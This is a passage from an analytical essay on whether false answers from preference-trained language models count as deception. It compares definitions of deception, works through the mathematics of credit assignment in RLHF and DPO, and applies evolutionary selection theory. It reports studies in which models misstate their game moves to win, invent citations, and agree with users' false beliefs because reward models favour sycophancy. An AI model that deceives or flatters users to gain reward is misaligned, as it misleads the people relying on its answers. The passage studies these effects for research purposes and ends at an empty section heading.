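Both definitions become harder to apply once training is over. An ordinary user who reads the model's answer gives it no reward, so it is unclear how the model benefits. Kenton and colleagues allow developers to infer another objective from the model's behaviour outside training and measure benefit by that. The functional account doesn't need this step, because a function acquired in the past remains when circumstances change. For example, a stick insect's shape can deceive a zoo visitor even though the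 visitor played no part in its evolution.

Benefit can also depend on the task the model is performing. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) counts an output as deceptive if it contradicts facts available to the model and if a recipient who trusted it and acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. In the study, 18 models played simple two-player games in which the model chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. Every model misstated its move in some conditions, and misstatements were generally more common when they could win points. When a user asks for the depth of Loch Ness, a wrong answer does not help the model carry out its instructions, so the 410-metre answer would be an error rather than deception on this definition, regardless of why it was rewarded in training.

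The broadest of these definitions comes from Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals, but the false beliefs it induces must be more than a coincidence. If the policy often invents surveys because it was trained to win raters' approval, its inventions are deceptive. Park and colleagues also include models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. A model may make that claim only because people often write it. On the functional account this would be an error, since the claim did not become probable by misleading anyone training the model.

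In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) considers the definition by Park and colleagues useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a model favoured a falsehood. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit or deny it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. Nothing in the machine picks the denial for its effect on anyone, even though the result looks like deceit, and weighting the coins would only make that result more frequent. On the functional account, too, the machine is not deceptive, unless someone weighted the coins because the denials worked.

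Shkolnikov's own test is whether a model's preference for a falsehood depends on the advantage of misleading someone. This test concerns the model as it is now, while function concerns its past, so the two can give different results. A model might keep inventing surveys out of a habit that once fooled raters, even where doing so no longer gains it anything. Or it might work out a new lie for an unfamiliar situation, without ever having been rewarded for lies of that kind. Artiga and Paternotte could call the new lie deceptive only if the model, or someone using it, intended to mislead.

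The table applies each definition to the Loch Ness answer under two assumptions about its past. Under both, answers like it regularly mislead raters who would have rejected them if they had known the facts.

| Definition | False content was a free-rider | False content earned reward by misleading raters |
|---|---|---|
| Function: Artiga and Paternotte | Error | Deceptive |
| Benefit to sender, harm to receiver: Skyrms | Deceptive | Deceptive |
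| Benefit measured by reward: Kenton and colleagues | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Benefit measured by the prompt's instructions: Taylor and Bergen | Error | Error |
| Systematic false beliefs: Park and colleagues | Deceptive | Deceptive |

The functional definition is the only one under which the verdict depends on what training selected for. Someone who wants to warn users about unreliable answers may prefer a definition without this condition, since the harm to a reader is the same whatever training selected for.

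### Whether training can give functions

The functional verdict assumes that training can give functions. Several philosophers hold that it can, mostly in work on what the internal states of AI models represent. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 proposal that opposes them, summarises their case. A pattern of activity in a frog's brain has the function of carrying information about flies if it helped ancestral frogs to multiply by doing so. Learning from feedback can give functions in a similar way, and so can training, which preserves some of a model's internal states because of what they contribute. The argument extends naturally to answers that preference training makes more common because they earned high scores.

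According to the 2026 proposal, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks do not get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. The argument does not apply to functions that come from training, but it matters to Artiga and Paternotte, who allow functions to come from either design or training. A developer who does not know that a model invents surveys has not designed it to mislead anyone. If the invented survey has the function of misleading, that function must come from training.

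The 2026 proposal instead derives functions from what the people who design, deploy or use a system intend it to do. Its components then have the function of doing whatever contributes to that purpose, even if nobody understands them, just as certain minerals made Roman concrete last in seawater without the Romans knowing it. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. Inventing a survey would then be a malfunction, even if the habit had spread by misleading raters. The proposal's main argument is that researchers who study a model's internal states want to explain how well it does its present job, and its history matters less for that. This reason is weaker when the question is why false answers became common, which is a question about history. Both kinds of function can also coexist, so a chatbot could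 have the function of informing people because its deployer intends it to, while one of its habits has the function of misleading them because of how the chatbot was trained.

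## Credit assignment in gradient descent

A reward model scores each answer with a single number, and the training algorithm has to turn that number into changes to the policy's parameters. The standard method is the *policy gradient*.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives the answer y to some prompt, and let R(y) be that answer's reward. The average reward is

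J = Σ p(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Training nudges each parameter in whichever direction raises J, by an amount proportional to how fast J changes with that parameter. The list of these rates of change, one for each parameter, is the *gradient* of J, written ∇J. The rewards stay the same when the parameters change, so

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y)

There are far too many possible answers to add up. But the gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y), so p(y) ∇log p(y) can replace ∇p(y):

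∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The gradient of expected reward is the average of R(y) ∇log p(y) over the policy's possible answers, weighted by p(y), where R(y) is the reward for answer y and p(y) is the probability that the policy gives it. A policy-gradient algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from a batch of sampled answers.

Two more steps give the usual form. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log p(y) is Σ ∇p(y) = 0. Subtracting a constant b, the *baseline*, from every reward therefore leaves the average unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes estimates from small batches less noisy. The policy also writes one token at a time, so p(y) is a product of token probabilities and log p(y) is a sum of their logarithms. For one sampled answer, the change in the parameters θ is

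Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇log p(yₜ)

where α sets the size of the step and p(yₜ) is the probability of the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The factor R − b is the same for every token. If the 410-metre answer earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0.5, the update multiplies the gradient for "Loch", for "410" and for each word of the invented survey's title by 0.5. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls giving every token the same factor a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward.

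Tokens whose gradients are multiplied by the same factor can still be affected by different amounts. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the chosen token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the token already had. If "metres" had a probability of 0.99 after the figure, its gradient is 0.01, and if "410" had a probability of 0.03, its gradient is 0.97. The update therefore acts mostly on choices where the policy could easily have picked another token, whether or not what it chose was true.

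### Four answers worked by hand

Suppose a rater gives every confident answer a reward of 1 and every hedged answer 0, whether or not the answer is true, and the baseline is 0.5. Each confident answer then gets a push of +0.5 and each hedged answer a push of −0.5. The table shows the summed pushes for two batches of four answers.

| Answers that are | Two confident and false, two hedged and true | One of each of the four kinds |
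|---|---|---|
| Confident | +1 | +1 |
| Hedged | −1 | −1 |
| False | +1 | 0 |
| True | −1 | 0 |

In the first batch, the false answers are the confident ones, so falsity and confidence receive the same credit. In the second, one false answer gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5, so falsity receives zero net credit while confidence still receives positive credit.

The same thing happens token by token. Suppose the policy first chooses a confident or hedged opening and then a figure. In the second batch, one confident answer says 410 metres and the other says 230. If the two figures were equally likely after a confident opening, the updates to their probabilities cancel, and only the confident opening becomes more probable. In the first batch, every confident opening is followed by 410. If the policy always continues that way, the probability of 410 after a confident opening is already close to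 1 and can barely rise. False answers still become more common because the policy chooses confident openings more often.

Real batches usually fall between these cases. For example, a batch of eight answers might contain three that are confident and false, one that is confident and true, one that is hedged and false, and three that are hedged and true. The total credit is then +2 for confidence and +1 for falsity. When the baseline is the batch's average reward, as it is here, a feature's total credit equals the number of answers times the feature's covariance with the reward.

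The update can credit two features differently only if they vary independently among the sampled answers. If the policy never states a true figure confidently, more sampling does not help, because every batch will credit falsity and confidence equally. The developer needs different answers, such as confident true ones that someone has written or edited.

### What caused the reward and what the update reinforced

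In both batches the rater responded only to tone, so there was selection for confidence but not for falsity. The first update still reinforced false answers. If the rater had instead given a reward of 1 to false answers and 0 to true ones, the first batch would have received the same rewards and produced the same parameter update. In the second batch, that rater's rewards would have credited falsity and given confidence zero credit.

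A feature can also cause reward without being reinforced. If all four answers earn a reward of 1 because they are confident, and the baseline is the batch average, then the baseline is also 1 and each answer contributes zero to the update.

A developer can test what caused a reward by altering the answer and scoring it again. To find out what the update reinforced, the developer has to compare the policy's probabilities before and after it. If training made invented surveys more common, the developer knows that they were reinforced, but not whether the rater would have rewarded a confident answer without one just as highly.

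Zhang defines credit causally. The credit of a token, or of a longer stretch of text, is the expected difference in reward between what the policy wrote and a specified alternative, with everything before it held fixed and the rest of the answer generated in the same way. The credit therefore depends on the alternative chosen. If "230" replaces "410", the tone-driven rater gives the same reward, so the figure's credit is zero. If "perhaps 410" replaces it, the reward falls from 1 to 0, so the credit is 1. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of stating a false figure and the second the effect of stating it with certainty.

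Records of past answers and rewards may not be enough to determine this difference. Zhang proves that when something unrecorded influenced both the choice and the reward, the same records can be consistent with either positive or negative credit. Suppose an assistant cites a source only when its search tool is working, and always gets the maximum reward. The records don't include the rewards it would have received for citing a source while the tool was down or omitting one while it was working, and whether citing helps depends on those rewards. The problem is less serious for a chatbot answering a single question, since its choice of words is random given the prompt and cannot depend on the rater's mood.

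### Learned value estimates

One refinement replaces the fixed baseline with a prediction that changes with each token. In PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, a second model learns to estimate the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. A token's credit is then roughly the reward minus the estimate made just before that token.

In the first batch, a perfect value estimate would be 0.5 before the answer starts and 1 after a confident opening. The opening gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 direct credit and the false figure gets 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct if the rater rewards tone. But the credit would be the same if the rater rewarded falsity, because in this batch a confident opening predicts a false figure. The opening would then get all the credit even though the rater cared only about the figure. With value estimates, credit goes to the earliest token that makes the outcome predictable,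 which may not be the token that caused it.

Accurate estimates of expected reward are also hard to learn. Instead of training a second model to make them, VinePPO, a method that Zhang describes, samples several continuations from a point in the answer and averages their rewards. It did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems but needed many more samples. The continuations still come from the policy, so they contain a confident true answer only if the policy sometimes gives one.

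### Credit for single steps and claims

Other methods give separate rewards to parts of an answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often steps would be wrongly rewarded or penalised without such methods. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had each reasoning step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong and would have been rewarded. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9 per cent of the steps were correct and would have been penalised.

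One method uses a language model as a judge to tie each item on a marking list to one step of a solution, and adds the result to the credit for that step's tokens. It compares step scores across several solutions to the same problem, so a step that is equally good in all of them gets almost no extra credit. On a set of competition problems, 46.7 per cent of solutions had a correct answer and no faulty step, compared with 34.5 per cent when the marks were added into a single score. The single score had also encouraged the model to keep rechecking its work, often without finishing. This happened in 48.1 per cent of solutions with the single score and 26.5 per cent with step-by-step credit.

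False statements often make up very little of an answer. *BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied documents, tokens with unsupported content made up 2.77 per cent of an answer on average. The method extracts the factual claims from each answer, checks them against the document and finds the smallest wrong part. If an answer says that revenue declined by 11.4 per cent in 2024, for example, only the figure might be wrong. Each wrong token gets −1, the tokens of supported claims share a positive total of the same size, and all other tokens get 0. If an answer had three wrong tokens and thirty supported ones, each supported token would get +0.1.

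On the financial questions, 34.6 per cent of the original model's answers were free of unsupported claims. Training with a single right-or-wrong reward for each answer raised this to 90.2 per cent, and token-level credit raised it to 92.5 per cent. The methods differed more in how much useful information the answers kept, which was 39.1 per cent of the original amount with the single reward and 57.9 per cent with token-level credit. The single reward removed most of the errors, probably because they varied among the eight answers sampled for each question, but it also penalised correct statements that appeared beside the errors.

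Precise credit assignment depends on accurate labels. When Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the supported tokens as wrong, the combined score for accuracy and information fell from 53.6 to 33.2. When they instead left a fifth of the wrong tokens unmarked, it fell only to 48.7.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a supplied text. When they rewarded a small model only for correct final answers, its answers became better supported by the text but its reasoning became less so, because unsupported reasoning that happened to precede a correct answer was rewarded too. Their remedy is close to a controlled experiment. A checker finds the first unsupported sentence, and the model rewrites its reasoning from just before that point. If the original earns −1 and the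 new version +1, the shared beginning gets the average, 0, and each ending keeps its own reward. Without this step, the share of well-supported answers fell from about 80 to 67 per cent.

This kind of comparison holds the beginning fixed, but everything after it can differ. The new ending may be better supported, shorter and less certain all at once, so these features can still be confounded with one another.

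Step rewards also select for features of their own. Nie and colleagues had to penalize redundancy because models earned these rewards by adding true sentences that contributed nothing. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. This reduces the incentive to pad answers with uncheckable remarks, but not with easy truths. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested several such schemes and found that some rewarded length, format or brevity instead of factuality. One counted supported claims with little regard for relevance. About two fifths of the long answers from each method that produced them contained true but irrelevant claims.

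Some methods infer which tokens matter. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) presents a method for training with several rewards at once, where credit for other qualities can mask the penalty for one mistake. The method runs the model over the finished answer with and without the information used for checking, and assigns each reward mainly to the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two runs. In one example, the model wrote a database query that used a nonexistent table called "telefone". The method placed the penalty mainly on that name and the columns the query asked for.

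*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead uses the reward model's gradients to give more weight to positions where the update would move the answer in the direction that raises the score. This brings the update closer to what caused the score, but it does not make the score more accurate. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite a nonexistent survey, more of the credit could go to the survey's title and date.

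All these methods depend on the judge. A judge that can look up the 2009 sonar survey will penalise the right tokens, but one that cannot may reward those same tokens, and do so more precisely than a single score would.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the reward model and learns from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one. Its update for a pair is proportional to

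(1 − q) [Σ ∇log p(preferred answer's tokens) − Σ ∇log p(rejected answer's tokens)]

where q is the probability of the rater's choice according to how far the policy has already moved from its starting point. Every token of the preferred answer gets the same positive factor and every token of the rejected answer the same negative one. If both answers begin with "The greatest depth of Loch Ness is", the pushes on those words cancel. After the answers diverge, nothing separates the figure from the survey or the tone.

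The choice of pairs therefore affects which features get credit. Training on the original Loch Ness pair credits the wrong figure, the invented survey and the missing hedge together. A pair with the same survey and tone but different figures would test the figure alone. If raters chose each figure equally often, the updates toward each would roughly cancel over many such pairs.

Zhang reports a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO assigns credit to individual tokens. The change in a token's log-probability from the starting policy to the trained one gives that token's value, up to a term shared by all tokens that could have appeared in that position. This change helps show what training reinforced, but it cannot show that the rater cared about the token, because it reflects whatever the preferred answers had in common.

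### Chance credit

In a small population, a trait can become common by luck, as when the few animals that survive a flood happen to be brown. Biologists call this *genetic drift*. Something similar can happen when a model is trained on small batches.

Suppose that half of the policy's answers are false, regardless of tone, and the rater again rewards only confidence. In a batch of two confident and two hedged answers, there is a 1 in 16 chance that both confident answers are false and both hedged ones true, in which case falsity gets the full +1 push. The push on falsity is zero in only 6 of the 16 equally likely cases. In the other 10, the update pushes false answers up or down, although falsity neither affects the reward nor correlates, across the policy's answers as a whole, with anything that does. The effect shrinks as batches grow. The typical chance push on falsity is half the push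 on confidence in the batch of four, and about a twentieth of it with two hundred answers of each tone.

These random pushes average out over many batches, but not perfectly, because each one changes the policy that produces the next batch. If hedged answers with the right depth disappeared by chance, later batches would contain none for the update to reinforce. Small update steps make this less likely. Repeating the training with different random samples would help distinguish chance from a lasting association. If invented surveys spread in one run and decline in the next, chance is a plausible explanation. If they spread in every run, they either earn reward or accompany something that does, but repetition cannot show which of the two is happening.

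Sharing one reward among many tokens adds to the noise. According to Zhang, when an agent takes 100 steps before receiving a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per step is roughly a hundred times lower than for a model giving a single answer. Li and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their token-level updates vary less than whole-answer updates if an answer has few wrong tokens relative to its length. If every answer had three wrong tokens, 37 tokens would be long enough. In their experiments, the token-level updates were also about a seventh to a tenth as large as the whole-answer updates, partly because they ignore most of the tokens.

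### Whether training is a selection process

Sober's toy selects balls for their size without copying them, so the distinction between selection of and selection for does not require reproduction. But the functional account of deception requires a process that can give features functions, and philosophers disagree about whether sorting alone can do this.

In preference training, the sampled answers vary, but the algorithm discards them after the update. The parameters remain, but there is only one set, so no population of models competes. The process retains the policy's tendencies to answer in particular ways. A tendency to cite invented surveys, for example, can grow from 3 to 30 per cent of answers at the expense of other tendencies, even though no answer produces another.

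The traditional theory gives etiological functions only to things that get copied. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that *differential retention* is enough, meaning that one thing lasts longer than its rivals because of what it does. The main example is the competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, the synapses that serve the open eye displace many of those that serve the other. Synapses don't reproduce, but carrying visual information explains why the surviving ones survived, just as deterring flies may explain why zebras have stripes. Garson thinks that anyone who accepts deterring flies as a function of the stripes should accept carrying visual information as a function of the synapses.

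Garson treats trial-and-error learning in the same way. An animal tries several behaviours, one brings a reward, and the animal repeats that one more often. Preference training fits this description closely, although Garson is writing about organisms, not artifacts.

On Garson's account, strengthening something is not enough to give it a function. When one nerve cell often activates another, the connection between them can grow stronger without any competing connection growing weaker, and Garson says this at most amplifies functions the connection already has. By contrast, a language model's possible answers to the same prompt always compete, because their probabilities add up to 1.

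Instruction tuning is a harder case. It also makes some answers more likely at the expense of others, but it does this because those answers are in the training set, not because the policy tried them and they succeeded. Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitating another without anything like selection. Most of the rise in fabricated citations that Naboulsi measured came before any training on raters' comparisons. On Garson's account, imitation would not have given those citations the function of misleading raters, though preference training could have done so later.

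The usual objection to Garson's theory is that waves on a beach wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so the hard rocks are retained because of their hardness, yet nobody thinks a rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way.

Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, finds this restriction arbitrary. Two strains of bacteria with plenty of food can grow at different rates without affecting each other, and biologists still call the result natural selection. Small rocks that jostle one another in the waves do affect one another's chances of lasting, yet they seem to have no functions. Bourrat concludes that sorting without reproduction is selection and that the rocks' hardness has the function of resisting erosion.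 He considers this function weak and uninteresting because sorting can only remove some of the variants that already exist. When organisms multiply, a successful variant spreads and becomes the starting point for further variants, so selection can build complex traits such as eyes.

Garson later answered Bourrat and other critics by changing the definition of a population. Its members must now affect one another by using a common resource, as animals do at a waterhole. Rocks in a tumbler grind one another down without sharing a resource, so they are not a population. Garson also defends the requirement that members interact, arguing that whether they interact is a fact about the world, whereas a boundary drawn around the wolves of Idaho depends on who draws it. Probability is an odd kind of resource, but answers to one prompt share a fixed amount of it, so whatever one gains the others lose.

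Preference training therefore seems to pass Garson's test, though on Bourrat's view it would not need to. Bourrat's point about building on earlier success still matters for how strong a function training can give. If training only shifted probability among answers the base policy already gave, as in the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, it would resemble the sorting of rocks. In practice, the algorithm samples each batch from the policy that earlier batches changed, and because many answers share parameters, an update can also raise the probability of unsampled answers. A policy that has learned to cite surveys can then produce better-described ones, which raters can reward in turn.

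Bourrat proposes that functions come in degrees, and that a function's strength depends on how much of a trait's change is due to selection. For an invented survey, this would mean working out how much of its rise from 3 to 30 per cent came from its effect on raters, and how much came from its association with confidence and from chance.

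## Correlation with reward and cause of reward

A developer can measure how strongly invented surveys are associated with reward. To learn how much of the increase in these surveys came from their effect on raters, the developer must also know how much the reward would change if an invented survey were added to an answer and nothing else changed. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for how this association changes an idealised policy. Biologists have a method for estimating the effect of a single feature, developed for animals whose traits vary together.

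### How reward changes a feature's share

Shapira and colleagues worked out the best compromise between a high average reward and the penalty for moving away from the base policy, for a policy that could give any probability to any answer:

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(βR(y)) / M

Here p₀(y) is the base policy's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of training, which grows as the penalty gets weaker. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, exp(βR(y)), where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. M is the average weight over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

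Suppose that 30 per cent of the base policy's answers about Loch Ness are confident and false, 10 per cent are confident and true, 10 per cent are hedged and false, and 50 per cent are hedged and true. The reward model rewards confident answers, true or false, enough to triple their weight. The average weight is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Confident false answers rise from 30 per cent to 0.3 × 3 / 1.8 = 50 per cent, and hedged false answers fall from 10 to 5.6 per cent. The total share of false answers rises from 40 to 55.6 per cent, although an answer's truth had no effect on its reward.

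The main theorem gives this change for any feature. Let z be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the others. Training changes the feature's share by

Cov(z, exp(βR)) / M

where Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature have higher weights on average than answers without it. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the same change equals

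s(1 − s)(W₁ − W₀) / M

where s is the feature's share under the base policy, W₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature and W₀ that of answers without it. Three quarters of the false Loch Ness answers are confident, so their average weight is 2.5. Only a sixth of the true ones are, so theirs is 1.33. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.5 − 1.33) / 1.8, or about 0.156, which is the rise from 40 to 55.6 per cent.

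When training is weak, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR, and the change is approximately β times the covariance between the feature and the reward itself. A policy-gradient update on a batch of answers follows the same covariance. A feature then spreads if answers that have it earn a higher average reward than answers that lack it.

Strong training can reverse the direction of change, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's false belief gets a reward of 1, while 99 per cent of the answers that correct the user get 0 and the other 1 per cent get 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.1, so weak training makes them more common. At β = 1, however, their average weight is 2.7, against about 221 for correcting answers, so they become rarer.

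A reward model can also change a chatbot's answers without training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes a feature's share by N Cov(z, U^(N−1)), where U is the probability that a new answer from the base policy would score no higher than the given answer. This formula is exact if no two answers tie, whereas their formula for training describes an ideal that real algorithms only approximate.

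### From raters' choices to the reward

If the reward model favours agreement with a user's false belief, the preference may come from the raters. To trace it, Shapira and colleagues use comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, since only these can raise the scores of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones, or the reverse. They measure the raters' bias as the average, over all such pairs, of the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The log odds are zero when that probability is 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it.

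Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' scores. If raters' choices fit this model and the reward model has learned from enough of them, the raters' average bias equals the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers. If the choices don't fit, a positive bias still produces a positive difference, as long as the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error in predicting the choices.

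Agreeing answers can win most of the raters' comparisons with correcting answers and still get a lower mean score from the reward model. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60 per cent of the time, which is a log odds of 0.41. The tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time, a log odds of −4.6. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log odds, which determines the difference in mean score, is −0.09.

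Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

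They did test how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user offered a guess.

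Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these scores predicted how optimisation would affect a different policy. They applied best-of-N sampling to it, using the same reward model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on prompts where correcting answers had scored higher. Over the full set of prompts, the policy was also more sycophantic after preference training than before it.

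The scores do not show that agreement itself caused the higher reward. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. The agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right", while the correcting answer begins "Actually". Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have produced differences in assertiveness, sentiment or hedging, and that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. The reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging style. The prediction about the second policy does not depend on which explanation is right, because the theorem requires only that agreeing answers score higher.

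### The same rise from two rewards

Evolutionary biologists have a more general form of the theorem, the Price equation, named after George Price. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. If one type of parent makes up a share q of a population, and its offspring make up a share q′ of the next generation, its relative success is w = q′/q. The average value of a trait z then changes by

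Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over parents. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission, and points out that the equation applies outside biology too.

When the equation is applied to answers, q is an answer's probability before training and q′ is its probability afterwards. Training doesn't change an answer's wording, so Δz is zero and the first term accounts for all the change. Replacing w with exp(βR)/M gives the theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The equation still holds in real training, but answers share parameters there, so w depends on more than the answer's own reward.

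The biologist Steven Frank pointed out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that the Price equation does not contain enough information to follow selection over several rounds. In idealised preference training, a fixed reward model supplies the missing information, because each round multiplies the probabilities of the policy's answers by weights from the same scores. If developers collect new comparisons of the changed policy's answers and retrain the reward model, the old scores no longer predict the next round.

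The covariance between a feature and relative success is the *selection differential*. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, emphasise that it can be nonzero even when the feature does not affect success, for example because something else affects both. It therefore measures selection *of*, in Sober's sense, not selection *for*. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues likewise predicts which features will spread, but not which of them caused the reward.

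Suppose a second reward model scores false answers higher, regardless of tone, by enough to multiply their weight by 1.875. With the same base policy, this also raises the share of false answers to 55.6 per cent. The table compares the results of rewarding confidence and rewarding falsity.

| Share of answers (per cent) | Base policy | Confidence rewarded | Falsity rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and false | 30 | 50.0 | 41.7 |
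| Confident and true | 10 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| Hedged and false | 10 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| Hedged and true | 50 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| All false answers | 40 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| False among confident answers | 75 | 75.0 | 84.9 |

The selection differential on falsity is 0.156 whether training rewards confidence or falsity, so a developer who measured only the share of false answers before and after training could not tell which was rewarded. The two rewards have different effects among answers with the same tone. Rewarding confidence multiplies the probability of every confident answer by the same amount, so 75 per cent of them are still false. Rewarding falsity raises the false share from 75 to 84.9 per cent among confident answers and from 16.7 to 27.3 per cent among hedged answers.

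Stronger optimisation would also show whether the reward model rewards confidence or falsity. Suppose the user receives the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with ties broken at random. If the reward model scores confident answers higher, almost every answer the user receives is confident, and 75 per cent are false. Drawing more answers would not raise that figure, because a quarter of the base policy's confident answers are true. If the reward model scores false answers higher, more than 99.9 per cent are false.

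The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose against sycophancy can be applied without knowing whether the feature causes reward or only correlates with it. Its size is log(W₁/W₀)/β, the smallest that stops training from making the feature more common. If the penalty is applied to falsity instead of agreement, its size is the same for both rewards, because false answers have 1.875 times the average weight of true ones in each case. When the reward model prefers falsity, the penalty cancels the preference and the policy stays as it was. When the reward model prefers confidence, false answers stay at 40 per cent, but confident answers rise from 40 to 58.5 per cent, and 61.5 per cent of those are false. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise false answers during training, which is usually the hard part.

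### The selection gradient

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced a way to separate a trait's own effect on relative success from the effects of traits that vary with it. The method uses multiple regression to estimate how relative success changes with one trait while the other measured traits stay fixed. A trait's coefficient in this regression is its *selection gradient*.

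CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a supplement to an evolution textbook, illustrates the method with finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. In the drought of 1977, the birds ate the small seeds first, and most of the birds died. The survivors were larger in every measured trait, including beak length. The selection gradients indicated that selection had mainly favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks, with no evidence of selection for longer beaks. Longer beaks may have become more common only because heavy birds with deep beaks tended to have them.

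The Loch Ness answers have two measured features, falsity and confidence. Each has a variance of 0.24, which is 0.4 × 0.6, and their covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14. Each selection differential S is a sum of contributions from the two gradients G:

S(falsity) = 0.24 G(falsity) + 0.14 G(confidence)

S(confidence) = 0.14 G(falsity) + 0.24 G(confidence)

If the reward model scores confident answers higher, their share rises from 40 to 66.7 per cent, so the differential is 0.267 on confidence and 0.156 on falsity. Solving the equations gives a gradient of 1.11 for confidence and 0 for falsity. The whole rise in false answers comes from the 0.14 in the first equation, which reflects the tendency of false answers to be confident.

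If the reward model prefers falsity, confident answers rise only from 40 to 49.1 per cent. The differential is then 0.091 on confidence and again 0.156 on falsity. The gradient for falsity is now about 0.65, meaning that with tone held fixed, being false raises an answer's relative success from 0.74 to 1.39, where the average is 1. The gradient for confidence is 0, so the confident tone is the free-rider in this case.

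Gradients and differentials can have opposite signs. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, a review of forty years of such studies, reports an example from Lande and Arnold's paper. They measured bugs that had survived or died in a storm on the shore of Lake Michigan and found gradients of 0.58 for thorax size and −0.74 for wing length. Bugs with large thoraxes usually had long wings, which lowered their chances of survival, so large thoraxes did not become more common even though selection favoured them. The reverse happens when a rater marks falsehood down and training still makes it more common.

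Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare selection gradients with the covariance between a trait and success. The covariance cannot distinguish selection on the trait from selection on other traits that vary with it. Selection gradients can, but only for measured traits.

### When the gradient misleads

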